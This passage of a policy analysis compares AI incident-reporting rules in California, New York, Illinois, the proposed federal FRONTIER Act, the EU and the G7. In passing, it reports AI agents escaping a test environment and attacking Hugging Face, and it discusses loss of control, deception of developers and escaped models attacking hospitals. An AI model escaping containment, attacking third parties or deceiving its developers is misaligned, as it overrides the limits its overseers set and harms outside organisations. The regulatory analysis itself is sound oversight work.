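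In October 2025, MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, suggested that New York's governor might use amendments to bring the RAISE Act closer to California's law, which would help answer the complaint that states were creating a patchwork of rules. New York amended the act accordingly in March 2026, and Illinois then adopted the same four incident categories.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI uses the term "reverse federalism" for an approach in which states adopt compatible protections while Congress debates, and those protections eventually become the national standard. Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that this sounded "kinda like normal federalism".

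Developers benefit because a company that has worked out whether an event is reportable in one state mostly knows the answer in the other two. There is also a case for the approach the states copied, which is to mandate transparency. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, argues that this is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

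But the states aligned on the narrower definition. New York's June 2025 bill would have covered a theft of model weights that hurt nobody, if the theft gave evidence of increased risk. At least one American authority would then have heard about it and could have told others. All three laws now leave out such thefts. When authorities use different definitions, one can learn of incidents that another's definition excludes, and the states gave up that protection to make their laws consistent.

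The shared wording should at least make the states' yearly summaries easier to compare, but adding up their incident counts would be misleading. If a developer reports the same three incidents to all three states, the total will be nine, and readers may not be able to spot the duplicates because the summaries are anonymised.

### California's clause on federal substitutes

SB 53 lets a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead of California's. Section 22757.13 sets these conditions:

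1. The Office of Emergency Services adopts a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document.
2. The federal text's standards for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter. It doesn't have to require reports to California.
3. The federal text is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
4. The developer declares to the office that it intends to follow the federal text.

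The developer then complies with California's reporting rules to the extent that it complies with the federal ones. This applies until the developer withdraws its declaration. The office must revoke the designation if the federal text no longer meets the conditions.

California has probably never used this clause, because there is little to designate. The federal rule on disclosing cybersecurity incidents to investors fails the third condition because it is meant to protect shareholders. The voluntary guidance on "control incidents" from NIST, NSA and CISA is a better candidate, because a guidance document that "states" standards can qualify even if it doesn't impose them. But the guidance's definition leaves out a person stealing a model's weights, which California covers once someone is hurt.

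"Substantially equivalent" is also hard to apply to a rule that is stricter in one respect and weaker in another. Suppose a federal rule had a 24-hour reporting deadline but covered only cyberattacks. It would require faster reporting than California's rule but miss most of the events on California's list. The office would have to decide whether the faster deadline makes up for the narrower coverage. The better answer is surely no, because the deadline wouldn't apply to events the rule doesn't cover.

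The clause could also leave California with less information about incidents. A developer that used it might report only to the federal government, and California's yearly summary would then omit the incident unless federal officials passed the report on. California's officials can already send incident reports to the federal government, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the section.

### The FRONTIER Act

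The most ambitious attempt at alignment is a bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It grew out of the part on frontier models in a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. In June, Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compared that draft with the state laws. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the frontier model part as a separate bill in July.

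The bill borrows most of the states' vocabulary, including "frontier model", "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident". It also keeps their compute threshold of more than 10^26 operations and their figures for catastrophic harm. The important changes are to the conditions attached to those terms.

| | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to or theft of weights | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Always reportable |
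| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Always reportable |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable if it shows increased catastrophic risk | Same |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days or 72 hours | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Who can be fined for not reporting | Large developers | Every frontier developer |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation; $3 million for repeats in New York and Illinois | $1 million for each day of a violation |
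| Recipient | Each state's own authorities | A new Under Secretary of Commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in |

Under this definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach, since agents that leave their test environment and attack another company are out of control in any ordinary sense. The deadline would have been 72 hours, the same as under New York's rule.

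The bill also extends fines to companies with modest revenue, which the states require to report but don't fine. If Alder had $300 million in annual revenue, it could be fined up to $10 million for filing a report ten days late.

#### Loss of control without a definition

Like the state laws, the bill doesn't define loss of control. The omission matters more in the bill because the bill drops the states' injury condition, which excludes nearly every trivial case. On a broad reading, an agent that opens a file it was told to leave alone is briefly out of control. A duty to report every such case would produce the large numbers of minor reports that critics of broad duties fear.

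A narrower definition could solve this. The federal guidance on control incidents, for example, covers only "significant" uninstructed action. But the bill doesn't clearly let the Under Secretary add such a definition. The sponsors' summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority as narrow. The Under Secretary could require more information in each report, which would help align forms, but it would be better for Congress to define the term.

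The bill makes a smaller change to the definition of catastrophic risk by adding cyber weapons to the list of weapons that a model might help to make. The definition might therefore cover the earlier example of a gang that directs a model's attack on power companies, which the state laws probably don't cover. It would do so only if the model's help counted as assistance with a cyber weapon and wasn't publicly available, and the bill doesn't define "cyber weapon" either.

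#### Revenue and spending tests

Instead of the states' single test of $500 million in yearly revenue, the bill looks at the previous 36 months and requires both of the following, counting affiliates:

- **Large:** more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development
- **Very large:** more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development.

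The two approaches can classify the same company differently. Each hypothetical company below has trained a frontier model and earns the same revenue every year.

| Company | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | State laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research laboratory with few customers | $60 million | $3 billion | Not large | Large |
| Software company with one frontier model | $15 billion | $400 million | Large | Not large |
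| Leading AI company | $30 billion | $40 billion | Large | Very large |

The bill's test seems better suited to catastrophic risk, because a laboratory that spends $3 billion on AI is more likely to build a dangerous model than a software company that spends $400 million. It still does not cover a laboratory with no sales, however much that laboratory spends.

The duty to report incidents doesn't depend on a developer's size, but a very large developer must also hire a licensed independent organisation to assess how it manages risk, and the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment after a critical safety incident. This partly meets GovAI's recommendation for independent investigations. It would also reduce the circularity that Arnold and Llerena object to, because a loss of control would be enough for the Under Secretary to order an assessment.

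The Under Secretary must review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years, but can raise them and not lower them. The review must take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, even though these are a reason to lower the compute threshold.

#### The effect on state law

The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. It is unclear what "new" means. California could argue that SB 53 survives because its obligations already exist. A developer could answer that Congress wouldn't have forbidden states to "enforce" such laws if it meant to block only future ones. If the developer is right, California's clause on federal substitutes would have no effect, because there would be no state reporting rule to replace.

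The ban on state rules is also wider than the federal duty. The bill requires reports only about frontier models, but it blocks state reporting rules about any "AI model". The ban also mentions the material failure of a safety mitigation, which the bill doesn't require developers to report. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations escaped and attacked a hospital, its developer would not have to report it to the federal government, and no state could require a report through a law aimed at AI developers.

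States could still apply general laws, such as those on data breaches, and regulate the companies that use AI. A state could therefore require a hospital to report what an AI system did there, even if it couldn't require the developer to do so.

Timing is another problem. In its June markup of OpenAI's proposals for federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns of a gap if Congress displaces state laws before the federal system can work. The FRONTIER Act could create such a gap because its section on state law has no delayed start, while the Under Secretary has 180 days to set up the reporting channel. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, states might have to stop enforcing their reporting rules that day, and developers might have nowhere to send a federal report until 28 August.

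The sponsors have already made some concessions. According to a press release on Capitol Releases, they spent seven weeks reworking the June draft, partly to narrow its effect on state law. In the release, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the revised bill by far the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere, but notes that it still has some flaws.

None of this is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July and lists it as pending there in September. On 19 November, three other House members announced an outline for separate bipartisan legislation (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Supporters of federal rules may therefore have to choose between two sets of definitions before they can replace the states' definitions.

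### The June 2026 executive order

According to Lawfare, a legal publication, President Trump's executive order of June 2026 calls for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. How officials apply the framework determines which models count in practice, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Developers and states therefore have no published practice to align with.

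Even a clear definition of which models are covered would do little to improve incident reporting. Early access lets officials test a model before customers use it, but many of the 2026 incidents happened inside companies during training and testing, often well before release.

### California's proposed repairs

After the Hugging Face breach, four sets of proposals or orders addressed California's rules. They differ in how much they would change the definition of an incident.

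| Step | Change to the definition | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's proposals, 21 August | Adds conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information | Company proposal |
| Governor Newsom's order, September | None; asks experts for recommendations | Order to state agencies |
| Carnegie Endowment's report, 10 November | No specific wording in its summary; asks for sufficient information on serious incidents | Recommendation |
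| State recommendations, 18 November | Wider incident reporting, with no new events named in the announcement | Needs legislation |

OpenAI's proposal is the most specific. The Next Web reports that the company wants SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. SB 53's reporting duty already covers unreleased models, so the larger changes are the monitoring duty and the addition of potential incidents. Monitoring would make it harder for a developer to avoid discovering an incident, which lengthening the list of reportable events can't do.

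The proposed event has no injury condition, and the words "could bypass" suggest that an unsuccessful attack might count. But the definition fits OpenAI's own accident rather closely and misses other serious events:

- A theft of Alder's weights wouldn't count, because the victim is the developer and not a third party.
- An agent that wiped a bank's records without exposing them might not count, because the definition refers to confidential information.
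- An agent that escaped and only posted on a public website probably wouldn't count.

OpenAI made the request in the last days of the California legislature's session. In November, the state was still making recommendations.

Newsom's order had brought together a group of experts to propose updates to the state's AI safety laws. It also directed agencies to speed up work on two recently signed acts, one on independent verification organisations and one creating a register of AI auditors. Neither act changes which incidents a developer must report under SB 53, though better auditors might find more incidents.

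*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents the resulting recommendations, which would expand incident reporting, let the state order a dangerous model to shut down in an emergency, and replace some of the companies' own safety standards with state standards. The announcement refers to standards for "all AI companies". Taken literally, that would remove the 10^26 threshold for those standards, though the state may mean only frontier developers.

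State-written standards could make risk thresholds more consistent, since SB 53 now lets every company choose its own. They could also make California's definition differ from New York's and Illinois's. If California drops the injury condition and the other two keep it, the states will lose their common definition less than a year after all three laws are in force. That would be a reasonable tradeoff for getting reports of stolen model weights and escaped agents, and the other states have already copied California once, so they may do so again.

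The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* focuses on implementing the existing law. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list California's early choices, such as which companies to cover and how to sort information about incidents. Sorting will matter more if the state widens the definition. The report may have some influence in the state, since one of its writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

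### International efforts

The OECD's definitions have spread further than its 2025 reporting form. The European Commission has said it seeks to align its draft guidance on serious incidents with the OECD's work, and Schwab and colleagues used the OECD's definition to compare twenty jurisdictions. The forms developers must fill in still differ, for example in whether developers must state an incident's severity.

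The G7 countries, by contrast, have agreed on a reporting form but not on a definition. Their Hiroshima Process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, and in February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire asking companies how they follow it. About 20 organisations took part in the first round. Every participant answers the same questions, and the OECD publishes the answers. But companies describe how they manage incidents in general and don't report particular ones, so the process sets no threshold or deadline for reporting. Two companies could both say they respond promptly to serious incidents but count different events as serious.

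#### The EU's single entry point

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single online entry point for incident reports under several EU laws, including those on data protection, network security and financial resilience. A company would submit its information once, and the system would pass it to each authority that needs it.

The proposal mainly aligns the channel for reporting incidents. Each law would still have its own definition of a reportable incident, though the one in data protection law would narrow. Companies would have to notify the authority only of breaches likely to create a high risk for people, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72.

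The AI Act isn't among the laws that the proposal connects. In the earlier example of the French hospital group, the hospitals and the insurer could use the entry point to report the exposed records, the frozen admissions system and the failed claims service. The maker of the AI tool would still report the unequal treatment separately, and Alder would report to the AI Office. Officials would have to work out for themselves that all these reports concerned the same faulty update.

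#### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact would cover disclosure of risks and incidents, human oversight, independent checks and beneficial use.

The compact is still only a proposal, but a G20 agreement could reach nearly all frontier developers because the group includes the United States, China and the EU. That breadth also makes a precise definition harder to negotiate, since China's rules cover illegal content, the EU's cover violations of fundamental rights, and the American states' cover neither. Governments might more easily agree on a shared duty to disclose escapes by AI agents, because they wouldn't need to agree on what counts as harmful speech or discrimination.

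### The cybersecurity precedent

The United States has tried to align a much larger set of incident rules, those for reporting cyberattacks. A 2022 law created a council of federal agencies to harmonise them. The Department of Homeland Security's *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government* (2023) reports that the council found 45 federal reporting requirements in force, administered by 22 agencies, and seven more proposed.

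The report offered agencies a model definition, deadline (72 hours) and form. While a company was still investigating, the definition included incidents that "could reasonably lead to" one of the listed harms. Similar wording would make the state AI laws less circular.

The model was not binding, and agencies kept rules designed for their own purposes. The Securities and Exchange Commission still ties its reporting deadline to whether an incident is material, because it wants to inform investors. CISA, which wants to warn other possible victims, proposed a rule in 2024 with a separate definition of a substantial incident. It missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing that rule.

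AI has far fewer rules to reconcile than cybersecurity does, which is a reason to settle a definition before more agencies write their own. The cyber experience also suggests that a definition offered as a model achieves little unless a legislature requires its use. The three states got further with a shared text because each enacted it.

The 2022 law contains an exception that California could copy. A company does not have to report to CISA if it must give substantially similar information to another agency within a similar time. The exception applies only if the two agencies have an agreement and a way to share the report, so CISA still receives the information. California's clause on federal substitutes has no such condition, but the Office of Emergency Services could refuse to designate any federal rule until the federal government agrees to share the reports with it.
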